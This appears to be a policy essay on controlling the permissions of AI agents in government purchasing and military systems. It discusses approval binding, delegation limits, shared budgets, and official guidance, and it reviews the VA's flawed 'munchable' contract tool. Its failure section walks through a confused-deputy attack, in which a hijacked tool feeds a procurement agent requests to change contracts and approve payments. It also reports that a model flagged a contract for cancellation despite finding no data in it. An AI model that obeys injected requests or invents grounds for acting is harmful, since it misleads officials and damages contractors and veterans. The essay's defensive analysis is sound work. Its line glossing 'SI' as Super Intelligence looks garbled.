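The official reads and approves the laptop request, which is for 40 laptops at $1,150 each, or $46,000 in total. To bind her approval to that request, the software can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the quantity, price or contract number. Before placing the order, the software computes the code again and compares the two. SUDP applies the same principle. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, the user approves a standardised description of the operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it.

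Overnight the price rises to $1,290 per laptop, so 40 laptops cost $51,600. The new request does not match the one the official approved, so her approval lapses. She cannot approve the new one because its total is $1,600 over her limit. She could buy 38 laptops for $49,020 or ask someone with a higher limit to approve the request.

If the price had risen only to $1,200, the total would have been $48,000. Her approval would still have lapsed, but she could have renewed it. The software has to check the approval and the spending limit separately. If it checked only the limit, it would spend $48,000 when she had agreed to $46,000. If it checked only for a matching approval, she could approve $51,600 and the order would go out even though it exceeds her limit.

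With exact matching, a one-dollar discount would also cancel the approval. The official could instead approve 40 laptops at up to $1,250 each, which would use all of her $50,000 at the maximum price. She would get fewer requests but would not know the final price when she approved the purchase. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which is a good argument for approving price ranges for routine purchases.

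Requiring approval only for actions that nobody can undo also reduces the number of requests. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue for stricter controls on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an outside email than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. But a flag is easy to reverse only if someone reviews it before acting on it. ChatGPT's answers about the humanities grants were also flags, and DOGE's staff ended grants based on them.

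Wei and Xiong treat spending, disclosure and physical action as irreversible, and require fresh human approval and separation of duties for all three. On a strict reading, their rule would forbid a standing permission to reorder ten laptops a month. The rule seems excessive for small purchases that the agency can return, but reasonable for a payment to a new bank account or an attack on a building.

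### Narrower permissions, stated as effects

An official cannot pass on permissions she does not have, and neither can an agent that receives some of hers. If C is the set of things the delegator may do and C′ is the set the delegate may do, then C′ must be a subset of C. The official can let the agent spend $46,000 on laptops. The agent can then let a second agent read suppliers' prices without letting it buy anything. In Wei and Xiong's version of the rule, conditions also carry over. If the official's own permission requires a manager's signature, the agent's must too. The agent may add conditions but not remove any.

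Software can test this rule quickly. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report on a system called cA2A that checked 5,400 generated chains of delegation and took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. At that rate, a chain of ten agents would add roughly two milliseconds to an order.

The subset rule does not check whether the person at the start of the chain had legal authority. If a director with no warrant delegates a narrowed permission, every link still passes.

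The items in the sets matter as much as the rule. Most systems list tools, so an agent is either allowed to use "create order" or not. Wei and Xiong argue that the sets should instead list effects, such as reading a record, disclosing it to someone, changing it or spending money. The laptop agent's permission would then cover spending up to $46,000 on laptops under contract 0417 and disclosing the delivery address to the supplier.

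Suppose the maker of the ordering tool releases an update that sends the agency's equipment inventory to an outside pricing service. A permission to use the tool would still pass because the tool's name is the same, but a permission that lists permitted effects would not cover this disclosure, and the engine would refuse the request.

To decide whether to refuse a call to a tool, the engine has to know what the tool does. Wei and Xiong use an "effect contract" for this, an idea they credit to Zhou and Zhang. It is a signed list of everything that a call to a particular version of the tool could cause. The engine refuses the call if the list is missing, belongs to an older version, or is too vague. For example, if a mail service cannot certify that a message addressed to Alice will go only to Alice, the engine blocks even a legitimate message to her. Officials care more about an action's effects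 than about which tool carries it out, but somebody has to write these lists and keep them accurate, and a poor list will block useful work.

### One budget for two agents

Narrowing each agent's permission does not limit what the agents do together. Suppose the official's agent divides the search between two sub-agents and gives each a limit of $50,000. Neither limit is higher than the official's own, so both pass the subset test. Each sub-agent then orders 40 laptops at $1,150 apiece. The agency has bought 80 laptops for $92,000, which is $42,000 more than the official was allowed to spend, although neither sub-agent exceeded its limit.

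The agents should share a ledger that records how much of the $50,000 remains. An agent must reserve money in the ledger before ordering. The first reservation leaves $4,000, so the ledger rejects the second. This is better than giving each agent $25,000, which would also keep the total within bounds but would prevent either from placing the $46,000 order.

The ledger has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step, called an atomic operation. Otherwise both agents could see $50,000 available before either had reserved anything. Each order also needs a key that stays the same if the agent tries again, so that a repeated message does not trigger a second order for 40 laptops. If no confirmation arrives, Wei and Xiong's ledger treats the money as spent until someone finds out what happened.

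Even with a shared budget for each task, an agent could spend $250,000 by splitting the work into five tasks, each with a new $50,000 budget. US purchasing rules have long barred officials from splitting purchases to stay under a threshold. The software equivalent is a running total of the official's spending across all her tasks. Wei and Xiong accept that keeping this total concentrates a lot of information in the service that issues permissions.

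### What the formal model proves

Wei and Xiong's Agentic Access Control (AGAC) model permits an action when (1) the planned effects fall within the task's permission, (2) the effects of each tool call do too, (3) any required approvals are in place and no data goes to a forbidden recipient, and (4) the ledger accepts the reservation. Wei and Xiong prove five results about this test, each of which depends on something engineers have to provide.

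| Result | In the laptop example | What engineers have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation cannot add permissions | A price-checking agent cannot acquire the power to buy | Signed credentials and a check on every action |
| Data cannot widen a permission | A sentence in a quotation cannot raise the spending limit | Signed permissions that arrive separately from documents and messages |
| Every effect lies within the permission | The ordering tool cannot also disclose the inventory | Accurate effect contracts and no route around the check |
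| A shared budget holds | Two agents cannot spend $92,000 between them | An atomic ledger that refuses orders when it is unavailable |
| Restrictions survive between systems | "40 laptops" does not turn into "may create orders" | Messages that carry every restriction with its meaning intact |

The proofs are short, and most follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, if every tool's list of effects is accurate and every effect passes a check, then no effect falls outside the permission. The exercise is useful mainly for the right-hand column, which lists what an agency should build and what an auditor should test.

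The most doubtful assumption is that effect contracts are accurate. The third result explicitly depends on it, and the first two also need it in practice, because the engine judges each call by its listed effects. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the effects of outside services whose workings are hidden can only be estimated from documentation, analysis and observed behaviour. In their scheme, the tool's operator or an auditor authorised by the operator signs the list of effects, so the signer is not independent of the operator. The model also assumes that the enforcement code, the ledger and the service that issues permissions are trustworthy.

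A permission check limits how data can affect an AI model's actions, but does not eliminate that influence. Wei and Xiong give the example of an assistant that is allowed to send an expense summary to a user's manager, Alice. A receipt in the file says "also copy finance-bob". If the permission names only Alice, the check blocks any message to Bob, whether or not the receipt influenced the model. But if the permission names both, the receipt can still influence which of them gets the summary.

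This limits Wei and Xiong's broader claim that agents should be controlled by authorisation rather than by training models to behave as intended. If an authorised official had given an agent permission to end any humanities grant, that permission would have covered all of DOGE's terminations, however poor ChatGPT's reasons were. A permission check can confine a bad recommendation to the acts that an official has allowed, but it does not test whether those acts are sensible.

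Wei and Xiong have specified the model but not measured it in use. They compared 55 recent systems with its five parts (permissions, planning, delegation, data flow and current state) and found none that covered all five. Because they defined the parts themselves, the comparison mainly shows that the parts exist separately and that nobody has yet combined them.

### Expiry, withdrawal and the last check

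A permission ends when its token expires at a set time or when someone revokes it early, for instance because the official has moved to another job. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents are fixed once it has been issued. If the purchasing system checks only the token, a 15-minute token will therefore keep working for up to 15 minutes after the permission is revoked, and a one-year token for up to a year.

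Ibrahim and Li would treat delegation as a set of conditions that the software evaluates at each request. In one of their examples, an agent may read an employee's mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company's network. If it connects from outside, its next request fails even though nobody has revoked its permission. This approach handles change better than a fixed token, but the software needs current information about every condition.

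To handle withdrawals, Wei and Xiong number each version of a permission. When the official withdraws version 1, the ledger stops accepting reservations under it. The system may still be able to cancel an order it has already submitted, but it cannot take back information the agent has sent to a supplier. Withdrawal is more complicated if several officials share an agent. Under VERA, Zhou and Zhang's scheme, an agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of delegation remains valid. The agent may therefore keep working under one official's delegation after another official has withdrawn hers.

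An order can also wait in a queue while circumstances change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes giving the agent's current permissions a number, called an epoch, and raising it whenever they change. In the paper's example, a trading agent gets authorisation for an order in epoch 41. Before the order leaves the queue, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The system makes this cut by recalculating what the existing policy allows, without anyone editing a policy or withdrawing a credential. The enforcement point then refuses the order because its epoch number is out of date, and the order must go through the whole check again.

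Shajari tested this with a simulated broker in a single trading setting, and the software rejected outdated orders as intended. The test shows that the mechanism can work in code, but provides little evidence of how it would perform in a purchasing office or a command centre. He also notes that the protection is weaker if a program checks the epoch and places the order in separate steps, because the permission can change in between.

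For the laptops, the purchasing system should repeat the whole check just before it sends the order. It should confirm that the official is still in post, the contract is in force, the price matches the approved one, and the money is still reserved. The check will miss any change that has not yet been entered in the records it uses.

A final check can also fail because the system cannot reach the ledger, in which case Wei and Xiong require the system to refuse the action. A purchasing office can usually wait an hour for its laptops, but a military unit might not accept that delay. Its commanders would then have to decide in advance what the software may do without a connection, and record that decision.

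### Rules written by people and rules derived by models

An agency can write the policy engine's rules itself or have an AI model derive them. An official might write that no order may exceed $50,000 and that the contract must be in force. A model given the instruction to replace 40 laptops could derive a tighter rule, such as one that allows the purchase of up to 40 laptops and nothing else. The derived rule would stop an agent from buying $50,000 worth of monitors, which the official's rules would allow.

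Written rules are easier to account for, because a contracting officer can read them and take responsibility for them, and an auditor can run them again years later. Their main weakness is that they cover only what the author anticipated. They also depend on accurate translation from policy into code. Zhou and Zhang make this point about systems such as AgentSpec, which lets developers write rules triggered by particular events.

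Several systems in the survey use AI models to help set the rules or write the checks. GuardAgent generates the code for checks, and ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents. Conseca derives a policy for each task from information that its designers have marked as trustworthy. DRIFT works out which tools the task should need and in what order, and can revise its constraints as the work proceeds. With these methods, people don't have to foresee every task, but a model may misread the task. It might turn "replace 40 laptops" into "buy computer equipment", which would again allow the purchase of the monitors. It may also produce a different rule from the same instruction on another day, so an agency that wants its decisions to be checkable has to save both the rule and the instruction.

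Other systems predict what a user would allow, partly from her earlier choices. This is a poor basis for an official act, though it may be convenient for sharing a calendar, because a prediction that an official would have approved an order is not her approval. Task Shield tests whether an action contributes to the user's task, and Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that an action can be relevant to a task without anyone having authorised it.

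The safest way to combine the two kinds of rule is to require a request to satisfy both. The written rule then sets the outer limit, and the derived rule can only narrow it. A bad rule from the model may block a legitimate order or fail to add protection, but it cannot raise the official's limit. The Progent system follows a similar principle by requiring approval before anyone expands a policy.

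### What NIST and Australia have settled

NIST has not yet settled much on this question. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues). It asks how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to link its actions to a human authorisation. The standards under consideration include MCP, OAuth and several systems for managing identities and permissions.

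According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration project was still at the planning stage. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls it a "potential" project and is still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, which the page now uses in place of AI.)

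If the project goes ahead, its main output will be a practice guide based on examples built in NIST's laboratories with commercial products. Such guides are normally voluntary. The proposed examples cover office work, cyber-security and software development. Office work includes generating recommendations for decisions, so the guide could help with the laptop order. But the initial project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, which may exclude a supplier's agent that negotiates with the agency's agent.

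Australia went further on 4 June 2026, when its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) announced an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard (DTA, 2026). Its *Design* chapter requires agencies to give each agent a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs, and to prevent agents from assigning access to themselves. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to make a human accountable for agents' decisions and to maintain human oversight, including a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

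The wording is weaker on some points that are very important for official acts. Agencies "should", rather than "must", restrict each agent to a list of tools, maintain approvals for high-impact tools and design the process so that agents cannot bypass approvals. The document's status is also a little unclear. DTA's *Introduction* describes it as best-practice guidance, but agencies that use agents are expected to apply it under DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*.

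The addendum leaves most engineering choices to agencies. DTA's *Integrate* recommends clear permissions and "execution limits" for tools, but does not specify whether several agents should share a limit. The design chapter describes access by tool and does not require approvals to match an exact request. DTA's *Decommission* tells agencies to shut down an agent's processes and remove or repurpose its tools, but sets no maximum lifetime for its credentials. An agency could follow all three chapters and still let two agents spend $92,000.

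Neither country has chosen a protocol for agents. Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial intelligence integration protocols standard (position)* lists five candidates, including MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. It advises agencies to be cautious about adopting any of them early and to deal with the known security risks first. According to Wei and Xiong, neither MCP nor A2A has fields for carrying an official's restrictions from one system to the next. They propose adding four: a label for the data's sensitivity and origin, a fingerprint of the restrictions, the version of the permission, and a sequence number that exposes repeated messages.

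## How do permissions and access controls fail?

Access controls for AI agents mostly fail in ways that security engineers know from other software. An account has too many permissions, nobody rechecks them, or several programs share one key. The procurement scenario in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners combines several of these mistakes. The US National Security Agency, one of the six agencies behind the guidance, announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

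### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that mistakenly uses its permissions to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records. A user who didn't have permission to change those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

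The procurement scenario is a modern version, and it unfolds in five steps:

1. To reduce friction, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad permissions, which it reviews only at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool cannot pay anyone, but the agent reads what it returns.
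4. The attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments.
5. The agent carries out the requests with its own permissions, and no alert goes off.

The authorisation check at the fifth step works as designed and confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments. The attacker never has to log in to the financial system.

The logs look legitimate because every entry is accurate. An entry might record that the procurement agent approved a payment at 10:14 and that the permission check succeeded. It does not record where the request came from, so a reader will assume it came from someone entitled to make it. Monitoring software is also unlikely to flag the approval, since the agent approves payments every day. The first sign of trouble might well be a complaint from a supplier whose payment went to someone else.

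To stop this, the system has to check that both the requester and the agent have permission before a payment goes ahead. The directorate and its partners recommend verifying who is calling and requiring a cryptographic signature on authorised instructions. A hijacked tool could not produce an official's signature. But if the official had signed a general instruction to pay suppliers, the attacker might still influence which supplier the agent pays. Having the official approve each exact payment would prevent this.

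### Excessive and outdated permissions

The procurement agent was dangerous from the start because its permissions were much broader than any one task required. The guidance also gives smaller examples, such as a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An agent can also acquire excess permissions by accident, for instance by inheriting a role meant for someone else.

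The organisation should give an agent only the permissions it needs for each task (least privilege) and withdraw any extra rights when the task ends. An agent that was only asking suppliers for delivery dates would then be unable to approve a payment, whatever an attacker wrote to it.

Wei and Xiong point out that permissions can match an agent's plan exactly and still be excessive, because another plan might have needed less access. Somebody therefore has to review the plan before granting the permissions it requires.

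Narrow permissions can also go out of date. In another scenario from the directorate and its partners, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside company and grants broad access at start-up without a thorough review. An attacker then takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on stored authorisation decisions, even for sensitive account changes that should require a new check each time. The attacker also reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation has not separated its agents properly.

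Checking every request against current information would have stopped the account changes. Better separation could have protected the refunds, though it would not have prevented the first intrusion.

### Shared credentials and trust between agents

If three agents share one static key, anyone who steals it can use every system that any of the agents can use. The log cannot show which agent made a request, or whether an agent made it at all. Cancelling the key stops all three agents.

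Separate, short-lived credentials remove most of this risk. The directorate and its partners also recommend a registry of every agent and its keys. Software blocks any key not in the registry, and staff regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. These checks would catch an agent that somebody built for a trial and forgot. Keeping the registry accurate would be a large job at the Pentagon, where staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents.

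Better credentials do not prevent confused-deputy attacks, because the genuine agent obtains a new credential for each of the attacker's requests. Having agents prove that they are running unmodified code, which the guidance also suggests, would not help much here either, because the attacker has changed only what the agent reads.

Trust between agents creates a different weakness. Suppose a payment agent pays every invoice that the procurement agent marks as approved. An attacker who gets a false invoice approved can then be paid, even if the payment agent has exactly the permissions it needs. The same trust can cause failures without an attacker. In one of the guidance's scenarios, overloaded agents produce invented output, which other agents accept as true.

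Wei and Xiong note that the signed "agent card" in the A2A protocol establishes who an agent claims to be but does not limit the authority that another agent passes to it. Besides confirming the other agent's identity, the payment system should therefore look up the approval in the authoritative record and check that it covers this invoice. Any delegation between agents should also have an expiry date and a record of who granted what at each step.

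### Restrictions lost between systems

An official's limit of 40 laptops can be lost if the agent's token records only a permission to create orders. Testing each system separately can miss this fault. The control is to send every restriction with the request and have the last system before execution enforce it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related loss of protection on real servers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, they tested 119 servers that give AI agents access to tools, 81 of which connected onwards to another service. Twelve servers used a safeguard called PKCE on the first connection but omitted it on the second. With PKCE, a program that starts a login must later produce a one-time secret to collect its token, so a thief who intercepts the login code cannot use it.

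### Measurements of live servers

The figures Wei and Xiong cite on missing authentication also come from this study. Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 candidate addresses using two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent each an opening MCP message, and 7,973 replied correctly. Of these, 3,233 (41%) offered tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) relied on static tokens or API keys, and 2,428 (30%) used OAuth.

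Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one was a customer database its owner meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

All 119 tested OAuth servers had a flaw, but they made up about 5% of the OAuth servers and were not a random sample. The researchers kept only servers that let new programs register automatically, then excluded duplicates and servers they could not test. The excluded servers included 316 with strict corporate access controls, so the sample probably makes OAuth servers look worse than they are.

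The flaws also varied in seriousness. The most common, on 114 servers, let anyone register a program and choose where the server would send login codes, but an attacker would still have to persuade a user to follow a link and approve the login. The researchers confirmed the weaknesses without taking over real users' accounts.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a second study of internet-facing servers, found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited (92%) lacked OAuth, compared with 70% in the larger study. Static tokens were often predictable or empty, so they gave little or no protection. The study also counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run operating-system commands without logging in.

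Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling. A server could then use one user's permission to carry out another user's request.

Both surveys covered servers on the public internet, whereas purchasing and command systems usually run on private networks, so none of these percentages is an estimate for government systems. Zhou and colleagues also do not break down their results by owner.

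The causes are more likely to apply to government agencies. MCP did not require authentication when Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and it had no OAuth rules until March 2025. Zhou and colleagues think that many developers built only what they needed to make connections work, and used automatic registration because ready-made software included it. An agency that installs the same software may get the same defaults. Its private network would keep out most outsiders, but an employee or a hijacked agent already inside could use any server that doesn't require authentication.

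### The Army's battlefield network

The US Army documented similar failures in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and other companies. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

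According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, Chiulli wrote that any authorised user could reach all of the system's applications and data, regardless of clearance or need. The system did not log what users did. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua says the system lacked role-based access control.

The platform also ran third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessments. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities awaiting assessment. Chiulli criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

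Anyone who logged in to this prototype could in effect see everything. Without logs, the Army would have struggled to determine later whether anyone had misused that access. But the published passages concern data and applications, and do not show that any user could order an attack.

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement and the memo could both be right, because the memo covered the assembled system and other companies' applications.

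Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems. He said in an interview that the Army had fixed many of them within days or weeks (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). He thought one application still had vulnerabilities, so "immediately resolves" in Collins's headline is an overstatement.

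Later statements give more detail about software security than about users' permissions. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, still asking in October 2025, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" He was describing an aim for Army data generally. In May 2026 a division used NGC2 in an exercise that included cyber attacks, but the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) gives no results for access controls. The Army's July announcement that the system was "ready to scale" does not mention access controls or logging.

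The best public evidence of improvement concerns the outside applications. Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically. The vendors also replaced repeated password entry with a single log-in, because soldiers had been typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. This is sensible, but it makes the permissions behind the log-in more important.

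The Government Accountability Office's *Army Modernization* (2026), published on 20 August, examines how the Army is developing NGC2 and whether it has the schedule and cost information to expand it. The report does not mention Chiulli's memo or test the fixes. It says that the Army rated both NGC2 prototypes, including the one Lockheed Martin leads, as having low technical risk, and that future testing will include a review of system vulnerabilities.

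The Army may well have restricted each user's access and started logging activity, but these sources do not confirm either. Meanwhile, I Corps, a headquarters in Washington state, planned to start using NGC2 applications in September 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026). The official in charge of the programme said that new units might get less preparation time than the two divisions that tested NGC2.

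### Low-risk tasks or rapid adoption

The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They reason that hidden instructions can mislead an agent, that each added tool gives attackers another way in, and that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. They also consider the available tests and standards immature and, until these improve, want organisations to assume that agents will behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. An organisation can expand an agent's role gradually as evidence accumulates.

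The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, encourages defence organisations to adopt the guidance. The department's own strategy conflicts with it because it includes uses of agents that cannot reasonably be called "low-risk". In a January memo from the Department of War (2026), as the department now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the development of agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to an attack.

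Hegseth's main reason is competition. He describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, and expects soldiers' feedback to improve systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made a similar case for NGC2 in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), arguing that the side that can find a target, process the data and strike fastest will win. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer, responding to calls to slow AI development, called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach.

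The argument for speed is strongest where delay leaves soldiers with software that is outdated or has known flaws. Speed is a weak reason to omit access controls, because an automated permission check can take less than a millisecond. Most of the delay comes from reviews before deployment. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told reporters that leaving all the security scans until the end would "take forever", so the Army scans continuously as it adds software. This is a good reason to start reviews earlier, but not to skip them.

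Hegseth's memo orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to authorisations to operate, the formal decisions that a system is secure enough to use. An authorising official such as Chiulli makes those decisions. The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. An auditor who finds a control missing from a defence system should therefore ask for the board's waivers, since the board may have approved the omission.

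## What goes wrong when AI outputs are turned into contract, grant and payment decisions?

An agency that fixes every access control on its purchasing system can still cancel the wrong contract, because those controls seldom check whether a request identifies the right record or whether an AI model has reported the record's contents correctly.

### Five matching errors

Software can go wrong in five ways when it matches an AI output to a real contract, grant or payment. In the examples below, an official asks an agent to buy 40 laptops under contract 0417, or to cancel laptop repairs that the agency no longer needs. She has permission to do both and can spend up to $50,000.

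| Error | Example | Permission check |
|---|---|---|
| No such object | The agent cites contract 0471, which does not exist | Refuses the order if it looks up the number |
| Wrong object | The agent cites contract 0147, under which the same company supplies another bureau | Passes if she may use both contracts |
| Wrong facts | The agent reports a price of $1,150, but the contract price is $1,350 | Passes if it relies on the agent's figure |
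| Wrong operation | She wanted to cancel one repair visit, and the agent cancels the whole repair contract | Passes if she may do either |
| Bad total | The agent cancels four offices' repair contracts, each time because another office's contractor could do the work | Passes all four |

The check passes most of these because it takes the request as given, even if the official meant a different record. In the example with the wrong price, the laptops really cost $54,000, which is over her limit. The software would catch this if it took the price from the contract. If it uses the agent's figure, it calculates a total of $46,000 and places the order.

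A reference to something that doesn't exist is the easiest error to catch, if somebody checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also hears companies' challenges to federal contract awards, has received filings that cite invented decisions. In September 2025 it dismissed protests by a company called Oready for this reason. GAO could find the error easily because it keeps the decisions itself. A purchasing system that accepts a supplier's name as free text lacks this check and might create a new supplier record to match the name.

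Combined harm from several actions is harder to catch when the actions are cancellations. A shared ledger stops two agents from overspending one budget, but it would never block a cancellation, because cancelling a contract releases money. The agency would have to track something else, such as how many repair contractors it has left.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had nearly 90,000 contracts, and a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review theirs. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, started at the department on 17 March and finished the first version of an AI tool to review the contracts the next day. He had no experience of health care or government. ProPublica (2025) obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it had flagged. Its reporters then looked up contracts on public websites to see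 whether the department had cancelled them, as they explain in GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025).

The tool sorted contracts by whether they were "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the text of the tool's prompts. The code sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, to an OpenAI model twice.

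On the first pass, the model had to extract ten items, including the contract number, supplier, total value and contracting officer's name, and write "Not found" for anything missing. On the second pass, it had to decide whether the contract was munchable. Direct patient care was not munchable, and neither were necessary consultants whose work VA staff could not take over. Work "multiple layers removed from veterans care" was munchable, as were diversity programmes and anything employees could easily do themselves. The prompt also exempted many kinds of audit and listed 23 services to flag.

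Some of these instructions conflicted. The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment but told the model to flag "healthcare technology management", many hospitals' name for the department that maintains medical equipment. The prompt also did not define diversity, equity and inclusion, or list the services that federal law requires the VA to buy. According to ProPublica, every clarification DOGE added after earlier mistakes dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

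The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including several for office internet connections, part of the VA's own purchasing system and many of the audits that the prompt had exempted. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The model had sometimes read an outdated version of the contract and sometimes taken an irrelevant number from the page.

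One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model wrote "not found" in every field and flagged the contract anyway, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". This is worse than misreading the contract because the model treated missing information as a reason to cancel.

Lavingia accepted that the tool made mistakes. He said he'd had little time and had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract, although OpenAI had models that could read more than 50 times as much text. His main defence was that people would vet the list. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said he gave VA employees the list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that the department terminated nothing without human review.

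The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent", according to ProPublica's report on a congressional hearing. He said that senior leaders, contracting officials and the career experts responsible for the contracts all took part in the decisions, and that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

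### Would a simple sum have caught it?

If 1,100 contracts are worth $34 million each, together they are worth $37.4 billion, which is a lot for contracts that a department can supposedly do without. GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) reports that the VA committed more than $78 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025. The $37.4 billion is about 48% of that, so a check that rejected only totals above a year's spending would have let it through. The comparison is also loose, because a contract's total value can cover several years.

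Some closer comparisons would have exposed the error. On 5 March 2025, 13 days before Lavingia wrote the tool, the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) put the value of its nearly 90,000 contracts at more than $67 billion, or about $744,000 each on average. The tool's figure of $34 million per contract was 46 times that average. At that figure, the 1,100 contracts would have accounted for 56% of the money despite being 1.2% of the total number.

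The result looks even odder against the spending data. GAO found that five contracts for the VA's community care network, which pays outside providers to treat veterans, accounted for almost $32 billion of the 2025 total. That left about $46 billion for everything else, and the tool's $37.4 billion would be 81% of that.

The quickest test is to sort the results by value, which needs no outside data and would have shown the same figure about 1,100 times. Repeated values can be genuine, for instance when several companies hold contracts with the same ceiling, but this many should have stopped the run until someone found out why. A sum or a sort shows only that something is wrong, so someone still has to compare each contract with the official record to find out which ones are wrong.

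The VA later reported a total of its own that fails the same test. *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the department initially valued the contracts it had ended at $120.9 billion. That is 1.8 times what it had said all its contracts were worth. The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, put the value at $1.1 billion. A blog post, *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), attributes part of the gap to a single wrong figure. The blog is a weak source, so that detail needs checking against the inspector general's report. There is no evidence that the AI tool produced the $120.9 billion figure, and people using spreadsheets can make such errors too.

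### How many contracts did the VA cancel because of the tool?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) cancelled because an AI tool had flagged them. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled by June 2025, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and another for analysing blood samples. Even in these cases, the flag does not prove that the VA cancelled the contract because of the tool.

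GIJN's headline refers to "hundreds" of contracts, which is fair for the number flagged but misleading for the number cancelled. The VA announced 585 cancellations on 5 March, before Lavingia arrived. The "nearly 600" that officials mentioned to ProPublica in June may be largely the same contracts.

The overall counts of terminated contracts don't agree either. Two members of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) wrote to the inspector general that the committee's minority staff had analysed more than 650 terminations up to 30 May. The VA had given Congress a list of just over 445 in May, which the senators called "riddled with errors". They asked the inspector general to identify which contracts on Lavingia's list the VA had terminated.

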